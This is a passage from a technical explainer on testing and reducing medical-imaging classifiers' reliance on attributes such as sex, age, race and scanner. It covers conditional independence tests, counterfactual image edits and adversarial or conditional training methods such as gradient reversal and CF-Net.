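1. calculate a dependence measure within each diagnosis and average the results;
2. shuffle the sexes at random among the patients with an effusion, and separately among those without;
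3. calculate the measure again;
4. repeat the shuffling, say, 999 times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

If sex and features are independent given the diagnosis, the shuffled datasets have the same distribution as the real one, so the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled values. An auditor who reports dependence only when the real value is in the top 5% will therefore raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the measure or the distribution of features. A badly chosen measure makes the test less likely to detect real dependence but doesn't raise the false alarm rate.

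The shuffling must move whole patients, not single images, because images of the same person have similar features. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient. In the extreme case of 100 patients with ten identical images each, shuffling the 1,000 images separately treats them as 1,000 independent people, so the differences it produces between men and women by chance are too small by a factor of about three (√10). A test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time would then raise them more than half the time. Shuffling by patient is awkward because a patient may have an effusion in one image and not in the next. The easiest solution is to keep one image per patient.

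Shuffling also requires a mix of attribute values within each diagnosis. If every patient with an effusion came from one hospital and every patient without one came from another, shuffling the hospitals within each diagnosis would change nothing.

### Wrong and coarse diagnoses

The test conditions on the recorded diagnosis, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the labels miss a fifth of effusions, equally often in women and men. Of the 920 women recorded as healthy, 20 actually have an effusion (2.2%), compared with 60 of the 760 men (7.9%). A feature that detects effusions perfectly is then higher, on average, in "healthy" men than in "healthy" women. Its AUROC for sex in this group is only 0.53, but with this many patients the shuffling test would almost certainly detect dependence. The feature carries no information about sex beyond the disease, and the labelling errors are equally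 common in both sexes, so the false alarm comes entirely from the difference in disease rates.

A correct diagnosis can cause the same problem if it is too coarse. If men tend to come to hospital later, their effusions will be larger, and a feature that measures fluid volume will differ between men and women labelled "effusion". An auditor could condition on fluid volume instead, but volume is continuous, so there are no longer groups of patients to shuffle within.

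### The hardness theorem

Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2019) that no test of F ⊥ A | Y works in general when Y is continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which the independence holds, its power is also at most 5% against every distribution in which the independence fails. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for any sample size and any level in place of 5%, whether the attribute is continuous or, like sex, has only two values.

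The proof encodes one variable in the distant decimal places of another. For example, a dataset's features might reveal sex among patients with the same volume of fluid. If we changed the thirtieth decimal place of every volume to be even for women and odd for men, the exact volume would reveal the patient's sex. The features could then add no information about sex, so conditional independence would hold. But the two datasets are practically identical, so a test that reports dependence in the original will also report it in the altered version, where that is a false alarm.

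Nobody expects a disease to behave like this. In practice, the theorem means that any useful test with a continuous Y has to rely on an assumption, usually that patients with similar values of Y also have similar distributions of features and attributes. Shah and Peters conclude that researchers should use tests whose assumptions they can judge for their problem. Such contrived examples don't explain why conditional tests fail so often on ordinary data, according to He and colleagues, who trace those failures to errors in regression.

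### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed a test that turns the problem into two prediction tasks. Take one feature F, and fit one regression that predicts it from Y and another that predicts the attribute from Y. For each patient i, multiply what is left over from the two predictions:

Rᵢ = (Fᵢ − predicted Fᵢ)(Aᵢ − predicted Aᵢ)

T = √n × average of R / standard deviation of R

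Under conditional independence, the two remainders are uncorrelated, and in large samples T follows a standard normal distribution. An auditor would therefore report dependence if T were above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a representation with many features, Shah and Peters calculate T for each feature and compare the largest absolute value with a simulated distribution of that maximum.

The main assumption is that both regressions estimate the true averages at each value of Y accurately enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. An accurate model of the attribute can therefore make up for a mediocre model of the feature. This requirement is fairly mild, and statisticians are used to choosing good regression methods.

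However, the test detects only dependence that shows up as an average covariance. It would miss the feature that is 0 in men and −1 or 1 in women. It can also miss a linear relationship that changes sign, as He and colleagues show with simulated data in which the covariance oscillates as the conditioning variable increases. For example, a feature might be higher in men than in women among patients with small effusions and lower in men among patients with large ones, and the two effects would cancel in the average. Auditors can partly guard against this by adding transformed features, such as squares, or by giving different weights to patients with different values of Y, but they have to guess what kind of dependence to look for.

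### Kernel tests

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) looks for a much wider range of relationships. Its statistic is an average over pairs of patients:

KCI = average of k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) × (similarity of leftover features) × (similarity of leftover attributes)

"Leftover" again means what remains after subtracting what Y predicts, but this now applies to the long list of functions behind the kernel, not just the feature itself. The factor k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) gives more weight to pairs with similar values of Y, so effects in opposite directions at small and large volumes no longer cancel. He et al. show that the generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of KCI in which the kernels are very simple. With suitable kernels, accurate regressions and enough data, KCI can detect any conditional dependence.

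In practice, the test raises too many false alarms. If both regressions miss the same curve in the data, the leftover features and the leftover attribute will both still vary with Y, so they will look related. In one simulation with no true dependence, the test by He and colleagues reported dependence 21% of the time, when the usual target is 5%. Testing more patients makes this worse unless the regressions also improve, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect their errors.

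The width of the kernel on Y also matters. He et al. chose it to maximise power, which worked well when they fitted the regressions on 1,000 patients. With 200, it tended to select widths that picked up regression errors, and false alarms rose sharply.

In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) reduce the bias with a variant called SplitKCI. They fit the regression for one variable twice, on separate halves of the data, so that the errors of the two fits are less likely to be correlated. They also use data from extra patients for whom only Y and one of the other variables are available. This could suit hospitals, which often have the age and diagnosis of many more patients than they have images for. According to He and colleagues, four of whom also worked on SplitKCI, the method lowers the false alarm rate but is far from solving the problem.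 They also say that a test based on CIRCE is generally much worse than KCI, although CIRCE is useful in training.

Another family of tests clusters patients with similar values of Y and shuffles the attribute within each cluster. This is similar to shuffling within a diagnosis, and wide clusters have the same weakness as a coarse diagnosis.

### The partial confounder test

Testing a model's predictions is easier than testing its features, because there is only one number per patient. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes a test of whether the predictions are independent of an attribute given the true value of what the model predicts. It works with a finished model and requires no retraining:

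1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the attribute from Y.
2. Make shuffled copies of the attribute by repeatedly picking two patients and deciding at random whether to swap their values. Swaps are more likely if the new values are plausible given each patient's Y.
3. Calculate R², the share of variance explained, between the predictions and the attribute, for the real data and for each copy.
4. Report as the P value the share of copies with an R² at least as large as the real one.

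The copies keep the attribute's relationship with Y but lose any relationship with the predictions that Y does not explain. Swapping the attribute values of two patients with the same diagnosis gives an equally plausible arrangement, so the method extends within-diagnosis shuffling to continuous Y. It makes no assumptions about the predictions, but it assumes that a continuous attribute is normally distributed around the curve with constant spread. In simulations, its false alarm rate remained acceptable unless the distribution was extremely skewed.

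The test had good power to detect simple relationships. In simulations with 1,000 people, it detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, it detected one that explained about 12% of the variance 75–98% of the time. But R² can miss relationships in which opposite effects cancel, and a model's features can still depend on a confounder when its predictions don't.

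Spisak tried the test on models that predict autism from brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centres. Centre explained 16.9% of the variance in the uncorrected model's predictions, and the test detected a clear bias (P < 0.0001). After he corrected the features with ComBat, a widely used method for removing differences between centres, the figure fell to 5%, but the test still detected a bias (P = 0.009). A simpler correction, subtracting the effect of centre by regression, reduced the figure to 0.4% and gave a P value of 1.0. Both corrections raised the AUROC for autism from 0.71 to 0.75.

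The P value of 1.0 is a little odd, because it means that practically all the shuffled copies were more strongly associated with the predictions than the real centres were. That is unlikely under conditional independence, just as a very small P value would be. The regression probably removed too much by making the average features of every centre equal, even though the centres had different proportions of people with autism. The result is closer to marginal than to conditional independence, and a test for only large associations can't detect this.

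The second application was to models that predict scores on an intelligence test. After a correction for age with ComBat, the predictions were still associated with age in the marginal test (P = 0.048), but not in the test that conditioned on the person's actual score (P = 0.16). Neither result is strong, but an auditor using a cut-off of 0.05 would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

Spisak also offers a full confounder test, which examines whether the predictions are independent of the true value given the attribute. Here a small P value is desirable, because it indicates that the attribute alone does not drive the model's predictions. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of brain scans in the UK Biobank, used both tests.

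### Skin lesions

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) used conditional dependence tests to check whether a classifier uses a given feature. They examined two leading skin lesion classifiers, partly to see whether these relied on the signs in the ABCD rule, a checklist dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. They report that the classifiers also used the patient's age, skin colour and colourful patches in the picture.

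The result for the patches is the most worrying, since a coloured patch beside a lesion can't be a symptom. The result for age is harder to interpret. Older people have more sun-damaged skin, and "melanoma" and "benign" each cover lesions that look very different. A classifier that responded only to the lesion and the surrounding skin could therefore give scores that vary with age among patients with the same label, and the test would count that as using age.

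### How far 13 detectors agree

Since every method has blind spots, an auditor might run many of them and count how many detect a problem. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for this. It defines a shortcut as conditional dependence, I(F; A | Y) > 0. This is a kind of encoding, and it doesn't establish that the disease head uses the attribute. Some of the toolkit's detectors, such as the one for demographic parity, don't condition on the diagnosis.

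They applied 13 detectors to the features of seven encoders on CheXpert and four on MIMIC-CXR. Each analysis used about 1,300 to 2,000 images.

| Attribute | Detectors reporting a shortcut, CheXpert | Detectors reporting a shortcut, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6–8 of 13 | 5–6 of 13 |
| Age | 6–7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Race | 6–7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

These counts overstate the agreement. Three of the detectors always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none, and Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving them out. Without them, the counts are two to five of the ten remaining detectors for sex and two to four for age and race. A fourth detector, based on frequencies, also failed every time on artificial data with 512 features, and one of the encoders, RAD-DINO, has 768. Without that detector as well, only one of the remaining nine, a clustering method, found age or race in RAD-DINO's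 features on MIMIC-CXR.

Cajas and colleagues propose requiring several detectors to agree. In the artificial data, a threshold of seven out of 12 detectors produced no false alarms. But none of the MIMIC-CXR results in the table reaches seven, not even those for sex, which is easy to identify from a chest X-ray.

The linear probe usually detected sex but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the features encode sex in a simple linear way, and race in a more spread out or nonlinear way. However, Glocker and colleagues' single-layer probes did detect race after training on tens of thousands of labelled images. Cajas and colleagues' smaller samples, or their threshold for counting an attribute as detected, could equally explain why their probe missed race.

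The toolkit's within-diagnosis results come closest to a test of conditional independence. Among patients with one of four other labels, such as an effusion, four or five of the 13 detectors found sex in the CheXpert features and six or seven found it in the MIMIC-CXR features. Among patients with "No Finding", five detectors found it on MIMIC-CXR, but the only one that did on CheXpert was a detector that always reports a shortcut. That CheXpert sample had only 259 images, so most of the detectors probably lacked power, and the low count is not good evidence that the features don't reveal sex. An auditor could get a baseline for each count by shuffling sex within the diagnosis, rerunning all 13 detectors and counting how many still report a shortcut.

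## Would the prediction change if only the attribute changed?

An auditor can also test a classifier one patient at a time by editing a woman's X-ray to look like a man's and checking whether the prediction changes. This tests counterfactual invariance more directly than an independence test, which can miss an effect of sex that raises some patients' scores and lowers others'.

Petersen and colleagues point out that if changing only the attribute doesn't change a model's predictions, this should in theory be true at every hospital. Independence depends on the dataset, so a model can satisfy it at one hospital and violate it at the next. But testing whether the prediction changes is difficult because it requires a second image that differs from the first only in the attribute.

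### Warping brain scans

*Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* (Pombo, Gray and colleagues, 2023) describes CounterSynth, an early method for brain MRI that changes the apparent age or sex of a 3D scan by warping it. A network computes a smooth, reversible displacement that moves tissue without directly changing its brightness.

Pombo and colleagues only warped the scans because a generator that redraws the whole image often replaces disease it hasn't learned with healthy-looking tissue. A warp can make a brain look older while leaving a bright lesion in the white matter largely intact. Warping offers less protection when shape is itself a sign of disease, as in Alzheimer's, which shrinks the brain. They used the edited scans as extra training data, but an auditor could feed the same scans to a finished classifier to see whether its predictions change.

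### A diffusion model and a paired test

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, built a full audit from edited images. Their generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step until an image emerges. It also receives the attribute as an input, so it can produce versions of a patient's X-ray for different races. The procedure would be the same for sex, but their experiments on X-rays cover only self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). To test a classifier, they

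1. train an encoder that compresses an X-ray into a code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an X-ray;
2. train the diffusion model to remove noise from codes, given the patient's race;
3. train another network to shift each code so that it reveals as little as possible about race, as measured by an estimate of mutual information;
4. generate a version of each test patient's X-ray for every race, using the shifted code;
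5. run the classifier on all the versions and compare the results with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between paired values could be due to chance.

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, give the clearest form of the comparison. Let f be the classifier's prediction (1 or 0), Z the shifted code, g(A, Z) the average prediction for images generated from that code with attribute A, and h(Z) the average of g over the values of A. The classifier is invariant if and only if

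average of f × g(A, Z) = average of f × h(Z)

The left side minus the right side equals the average of (g − h)², which measures how much the predictions vary between versions of the same patient. If a classifier flags 80% of a patient's images generated as White and 60% of those generated as Black, then h is 0.7 and that patient contributes 0.1² = 0.01. Opposite effects don't cancel because the differences are squared. In the earlier sensitive model, where 60% of predictions depended on sex, the average change from woman to man is zero, but this measure is 0.15.

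(The 2026 paper prints the right side as a sum over the attribute's values. With three races, that sum would be three times the left side even for an invariant classifier, so the earlier form is probably what Ma and colleagues intended.)

### Detection and false alarms

Ma and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which they knew the attribute's true effect. They then trained ten types of network to detect five findings in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and saved ten versions of each, which gave 100 classifiers per dataset. They scored each classifier by its expected counterfactual accuracy, roughly the share of cases in which changing the attribute leaves the expected prediction the same, and counted those below 0.8 as biased.

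| Data | Classifiers | Flagged, biased | Flagged, least biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1,000 | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 100 | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 100 | 95.7% | 14.7% |

The rates in the last column are well above the test's 5% target. Some of these flags are correct, though, because a classifier can change its predictions in up to a fifth of cases and still count as "least biased". In the simplest artificial task, the rate for nearly invariant classifiers fell to about 5%. Even so, a flag is weaker evidence of bias than the 96% suggests. If only one classifier in ten were biased and the CheXpert rates held, more than half of the flagged classifiers would come from the least biased group.

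The results on real X-rays are also partly circular. Ma and colleagues had no real counterfactual images to check against, so they computed the grades with the same generator they used for the test. If the generator changes something besides race, the classifier's response to that change will count as bias in both the grade and the test. The artificial data are better evidence that the statistics work, but they don't show that the generator works on X-rays.

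Ma and colleagues checked the generator in several ways. A separate network recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated images. Networks trained to tell real from generated images did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Probes for race scored 0.79 to 0.89 on the original codes and 0.50 to 0.55 on the shifted ones. These checks are good evidence that the edits change apparent race and leave few obvious artefacts, but they do not show that an effusion survives the edit. The comparison of real and generated images also used only healthy patients.

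Switching the race in an image may also remove some effusions. In CheXpert, effusion labels are 8 percentage points more common on images from White patients than from Black patients. Suppose the codes have the same distribution in both groups, as step 3 intends, and the generated images match each group's real effusion rate. Then whether a generated image shows an effusion can't depend on the code alone, and switching the race from White to Black must change the effusion status of at least 8 in every 100 patients. A perfect effusion detector that ignored race would change its prediction for those patients, and the test could flag it as biased. This may partly explain why all the effusion classifiers had low grades in both collections.

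### What else the edit changes

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used four generators to change the apparent sex of patients in the NIH chest X-rays. They then ran separate classifiers on the edited images to check whether the edits had changed the apparent sex without also changing the effusion status.

| Generator | Sex changed as intended | Effusion status kept |
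|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98% | 67% |
| Diffusion model | 74% | 85% |
| Pixel-level flow model | 82% | 89% |
| RadCF (Xing and colleagues' own) | 96% | 81% |

The two generators that changed sex most reliably were also the worst at preserving effusions. Some of the apparent losses must be mistakes by the classifiers used to check the edits, but an auditor would face the same uncertainty. When a prediction changes after an edit, either the audited classifier responded to sex or the generator added or removed fluid.

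Generators pick up these side effects from associations in their training data. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that changing a patient's age with a text prompt also changed the effusion, although no one had specified a link between the two. That might be useful for discovering associations, but it would ruin a test of whether an effusion classifier uses age. Conversely, in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), edits meant to change only a finding in MIMIC-CXR images also shifted the apparent race and sex. The cause was a common technique for strengthening an edit, which also strengthens other attributes. Controlling the attributes separately reduced the problem.

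An imperfect generator can still be useful for comparing classifiers. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which they progressively strengthened the correlation between view and diagnosis. When they edited the view, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the classifier trained with no added correlation to 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed the shortcut. The 11% is a useful baseline because it may come largely from the generator's own errors, which an auditor testing only that classifier could easily mistake for bias.

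### Editing features in place of pixels

Editing a classifier's features avoids having to generate a realistic image. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* for a Parkinson's disease classifier, using brain MRI scans of 426 people with the disease and 409 without, from nine sites. They trained a causal generative model on the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, used it to remove the influence of site or sex from those outputs, and measured how well the classifier still worked.

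Removing site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex. The result for site is decent evidence of a shortcut, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a drop after linear residualisation. If some sites recruited people with more advanced disease, removing site would also remove real signs of Parkinson's. The result for sex shows that overall performance didn't depend on sex, but individual predictions could still have changed in directions that cancelled out in the AUROC.

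Vigneshwaran, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Improved multi-site Parkinson's disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference*, explain how a causal model answers a question such as "what if this person had been scanned elsewhere?" There are three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, averages 3.0 ml at site 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 ml, and 2.6 ml at site 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 ml. For a person at site 1 with a volume of 3.5 ml, a simple model would

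1. infer what is particular to the person, here a volume one standard deviation above average (abduction);
2. change the site from 1 to 2 (action);
3. recalculate the volume as 2.6 + 0.4 = 3.0 ml (prediction).

The answer is right only if the scanners cause the whole difference between the sites. If the people at site 2 are older, the calculation also shifts the person's measurements towards those of an older brain. The 2023 model assumed that site affects every measurement, and had neither age nor diagnosis as an input, so it would treat a difference in age, or in the proportion of people with Parkinson's, as an effect of the site.

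### What does a "male version" keep fixed?

Petersen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, even with a perfect generator, someone has to decide which features affected by birth sex should change in the male version of a woman's X-ray. These features include torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and the way some diseases present.

The choice of what else to edit along with a patient's sex can change the right diagnosis. Radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest. Suppose a woman's heart is 14 cm wide and her chest is 27 cm wide, a ratio of 0.52, and her X-ray is edited to look like a man's. If the edit widens the chest to 30 cm and leaves the heart alone, the ratio falls to 0.47, and a good classifier should change its answer. If the edit also enlarges the heart in proportion, the classifier should not change its answer.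 It would therefore fail the first test of invariance to sex and pass the second.

One option is to change everything in the image that differs with sex, so that the edited image is typical of men with the same diagnosis. If the edited images of women with effusions have the same distribution as images of real men with effusions, and the classifier gives each woman's original and edited images the same score, then women and men with effusions must have the same distribution of scores. This is conditional independence, so the requirement has the same drawbacks. Petersen and colleagues add that it also restricts how the model can use features that merely correlate with sex, such as body-mass index.

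The other option is path-specific invariance, which requires the prediction to stay the same when sex acts through some causal paths but lets it change through others. For example, a hospital might want its classifier to ignore breast tissue but take heart size into account:

sex → breast tissue → image (should not affect the prediction)

sex → heart size → image (may affect the prediction)

Path-specific invariance is closer to what most people probably want from a fair classifier, but it requires a correct and complete causal diagram, and usually measurements of every variable in it. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had implemented it in medical image analysis.

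Researchers use much simpler diagrams. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) has five variables for MIMIC-CXR (age, sex, race, effusion and the image) and assumes that age causes effusions. Changing a patient's age can therefore give the patient an effusion. Xing and colleagues leave out race and add the view, reasoning that people with severe effusions are more often X-rayed lying down. In their diagram, a single arrow from sex to the image stands for breast tissue, heart size and everything else, so an auditor can't use it to change one of these without changing the others.

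These generators also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the attributes and the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably violate this assumption and that observational data can't test it directly. They argue that the images can still be useful, and their test with a planted shortcut supports this for the imaging view. It supports the claim less strongly for sex or race, because nobody can plant a known effect as cleanly for those attributes.

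Race poses a further problem because it has no agreed anatomical marker for an edit to change. Ma and colleagues describe their edit as purely computational, which is a reasonable way to avoid claiming that it shows what a patient would look like as a member of another race. But the test then shows only whether a classifier responds to whatever the generator associates with a race label in CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, which could include differences in age, illness or the X-ray machine.

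### Scanners, stains and pacemakers

The objection is much weaker for acquisition variables than for race or birth sex, where an edited image can't be checked against a real one of the same person. Researchers can scan the same person or tissue slide on two machines, then compare an edited version of the first image with the real second image. Pombo and colleagues note that researchers often image the same brain with several types of acquisition, so some of these pairs already exist. It is harder to re-stain a slide cleanly than to rescan it, but neighbouring slices of the same tissue are a close substitute.

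Objects in the image are also easier to define. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues use a diffusion model to add or remove a possible shortcut, such as a pacemaker, and measure how the classifier's predictions change. A pacemaker often indicates heart disease, so a classifier may learn to rely on the device instead of the heart's appearance. The edit has a clear meaning because the device disappears and the heart stays the same. Petersen and Feragen, two of the critics of demographic counterfactuals, co-wrote the paper, so they apparently don't object to image editing in general.

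Even a clearly defined edit can go wrong. When Xing and colleagues edited the view, which a hospital could change by taking another X-ray, the checking classifier found the same effusion status in only 71% to 76% of images, a worse result than for most of the sex edits. Fluid spreads out when a patient lies down, so some of these changes may be realistic, and a second X-ray of the same patient could show which ones are. In a Brazilian collection, the generator successfully added or removed support devices only 73% of the time.

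Changing the hospital is also harder to define than changing the scanner. A hospital has its own patients, referral habits, protocols and machines, so an auditor has to decide which of these should stay the same. Scanning one person at two hospitals isolates the differences in acquisition, but a generative model trained on ordinary records from both hospitals will mix those differences with differences between the patients.

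## How are models trained to remove an attribute?

To discourage a classifier from using sex or scanner, developers can add a penalty to the prediction error so that training favours features that reveal less about the attribute. They can also resample the training data until the attribute no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. The two approaches work well together, partly because resampling removes the conflict between predicting the diagnosis accurately and hiding the attribute, which limits most of the penalties.

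### Gradient reversal

The best-known penalty comes from adversarial training. The network has the usual encoder and disease head, plus an attribute head that predicts A from the same features. If L_Y is the average error of the disease head and L_A that of the attribute head, the objective is

min over encoder and disease head, max over attribute head: L_Y − λL_A

The attribute head learns to predict the attribute, while the minus sign means that the encoder learns to make that prediction worse. The constant λ sets the weight of this second goal relative to detecting the disease.

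Standard training software only minimises a loss, so it can't directly train two parts of a network towards opposite goals. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attribute head. The layer passes features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the attribute head's gradients by −λ before they reach the encoder.

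Suppose the attribute head gives feature F₁ a weight of 2 and correctly predicts that a patient is a woman, with 80% probability. The gradient of its error with respect to F₁ is (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.4, so ordinary training would make the encoder raise F₁ for her, which would make the head more certain. With λ = 1, the gradient reversal layer changes −0.4 to 0.4, so the encoder lowers F₁ instead. For a man, the same step raises F₁. The two groups' F₁ values move closer together until F₁ no longer separates them.

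Ganin and Lempitsky wanted to adapt a classifier from one collection of images to another that had no labels, so the attribute they removed was the collection an image came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to networks of any design, and the method is often called DANN after that paper. The method does not depend on what the attribute is, so it applies equally to hospitals, scanners and sex.

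A short calculation shows which kind of independence the method aims for. The smallest error any attribute head could achieve is the uncertainty about A that remains once the features are known:

smallest L_A = H(A | F) = H(A) − I(F; A)

The encoder can't change H(A), the uncertainty about the attribute before the features are known. With an ideal attribute head, the encoder therefore minimises L_Y + λI(F; A), apart from a constant. The mutual information I(F; A) is zero only when the features and the attribute are marginally independent. In the earlier example, where 10% of women and 30% of men have an effusion, the penalty would be above zero for a perfect effusion detector.

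In practice, the attribute head can miss a pattern that reveals sex, and training then does not push the encoder to remove that pattern. The encoder can also raise L_A by making the head confidently wrong. This does not remove the information about sex, because swapping the answers of a head that is always wrong makes them always right. Training therefore has to keep updating the head, and the encoder and head can keep changing in response to each other without converging.

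### An attribute head for one diagnosis

The penalty becomes conditional if the attribute head compares only patients with the same diagnosis. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) introduced an early version for medical images, called CF-Net. In the main experiment, CF-Net used brain MRI to distinguish 122 people with HIV from 223 healthy controls. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45, so a network could do fairly well by treating an older-looking brain as a sign of HIV.

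CF-Net's age head trains on the controls alone. Everyone in that group has the same diagnosis, so removing information about their age doesn't penalise the network for detecting HIV. Writing Â for the predicted age, the objective is

min over encoder and disease head, max over age head: L_Y + λ corr²(A, Â) among controls

Each round of training has three steps:

1. update the encoder and the disease head on a batch of patients and controls;
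2. hold the encoder fixed and update the age head on controls, to strengthen the correlation between predicted and actual age;
3. hold the age head fixed and update the encoder on controls, to weaken that correlation.

Zhao and colleagues compared CF-Net with the same network without the age head. They tested both on everyone and on an age-matched subset of 122 patients and 122 controls. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that a network classifies correctly.

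| | Standard training | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| HIV detected, younger patients | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| HIV detected, older patients | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual age, controls | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The standard network's accuracy fell when age no longer helped it predict, while CF-Net's didn't. The difference was significant on the matched subset (p = 0.035) but not quite significant on the full group (p = 0.068). For the last row, the researchers trained new age heads on the finished features, which is a fairer check than using the error of the head that took part in the training.

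This form of conditioning makes the features independent of age only among the controls (F ⊥ A given Y = 0). It does not constrain the features of people with HIV, and the reported age correlations are for controls only. Zhao and colleagues conditioned on the controls because they wanted to remove only normal ageing. HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so some signs of age in a patient are also signs of disease. But a network that satisfies this condition can still miss the disease more often at some ages than at others. CF-Net detected 63% of younger patients and 76% of older ones, a smaller gap than the standard network's.

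Independence from age among the controls should at least make false alarms equally common at all ages, but the evidence that it did is weaker than the correlation of 0.12 suggests. The published accuracies imply that, in the matched subset, CF-Net wrongly flagged about 25% of the younger controls and 12% of the older ones, compared with 17% and 15% for the standard network. The subset had only 122 controls, so the gap between CF-Net's two rates could be due to chance, but these figures give no sign that CF-Net made false alarms more even across ages.

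The squared correlation is also a limited target, because at best it ensures only that the average age is the same whatever the features are. A feature that separated middle-aged people from the youngest and oldest could remain, because the two groups might have the same average age.

### Which diagnosis to condition on

In a second experiment, CF-Net predicted sex (the label Y) from the brain MRIs of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The attribute A was a score for pubertal development, which averaged 3.4 in girls and 2.9 in boys. The researchers trained the puberty head on boys alone, on girls alone or on everyone, and the choice of group changed the result.

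| Puberty head trained on | Balanced accuracy, matched subset | Early puberty | Late puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puberty head (standard) | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Everyone | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Girls | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Boys | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Because puberty scores differ between the sexes, training the head on both boys and girls penalised the network for telling them apart, and accuracy fell. Training the head only on girls did little better. Zhao and colleagues explain that few girls of this age had low scores, while the boys' scores covered the whole range. A head trained on few examples of early puberty can't recognise it, so training does little to remove signs of early puberty from the encoder's output.

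The explanation is plausible and suggests conditioning on whichever group has the widest spread of the attribute. However, the researchers had said either sex was suitable in theory, and the preference for boys is based on the results. A developer who tries several versions and reports the best will tend to overstate how well the method works.

When Y is continuous, no group shares exactly the same value. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem in predicting bone age from hand X-rays of 12,611 children, with sex as the attribute. They trained the sex head on children with a bone age of 75 to 175 months, resampled so that every ten-month interval had 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. With a sex head trained on all the children, accuracy was close to the standard network's. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if one group is entirely older than the other,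 no method is guaranteed to remove the bias from the data alone.

### Conditioning on every diagnosis

A developer can cover patients as well as controls by training one attribute head for each diagnosis, or by giving a single head the diagnosis as an extra input. The lowest error an ideal head can reach is then H(A | F, Y), where A is the attribute, F the features and Y the diagnosis. The penalty becomes the conditional mutual information I(F; A | Y), which is zero exactly when F and A are independent given Y.

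Networks learn from small batches of images, and Pogodin and colleagues point out that conditioning on the diagnosis splits each batch further, which leaves few patients to compare at each step. Suppose 95% of the training images show either healthy women or men with an effusion, and the other 5% are evenly divided between women with an effusion and healthy men. A batch of 50 then contains an average of 1.25 women with an effusion, and 28% of batches contain none, so comparing them with the men who have an effusion gives mostly noise.

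Their measure CIRCE avoids part of the problem because it needs only one regression, which a developer can fit before training begins. On each batch, the developer then only has to check whether the features are related to the residuals of that regression. An earlier kernel penalty needs three regressions, and the developer must repeat two of them on every batch because the features change.

An attribute can also be removed without an attribute head. Rasal, Kori and Glocker (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Observational Grouping for CXR Classification*, pick a diagnosis at random, draw images of patients with that diagnosis from different groups (men and women, for instance), and penalise the squared distance between their features. A second term encourages the features to spread out, because the encoder could otherwise reduce every distance to zero by giving all patients the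 same features.

For features F and F′ of two patients drawn independently from different groups, the average penalty is

average |F − F′|² = spread within group 1 + spread within group 2 + |difference between the group averages|²

Only the last term concerns the attribute, and it compares only averages. The other two pull together all patients with the same diagnosis, whether they have a little fluid or a lot.

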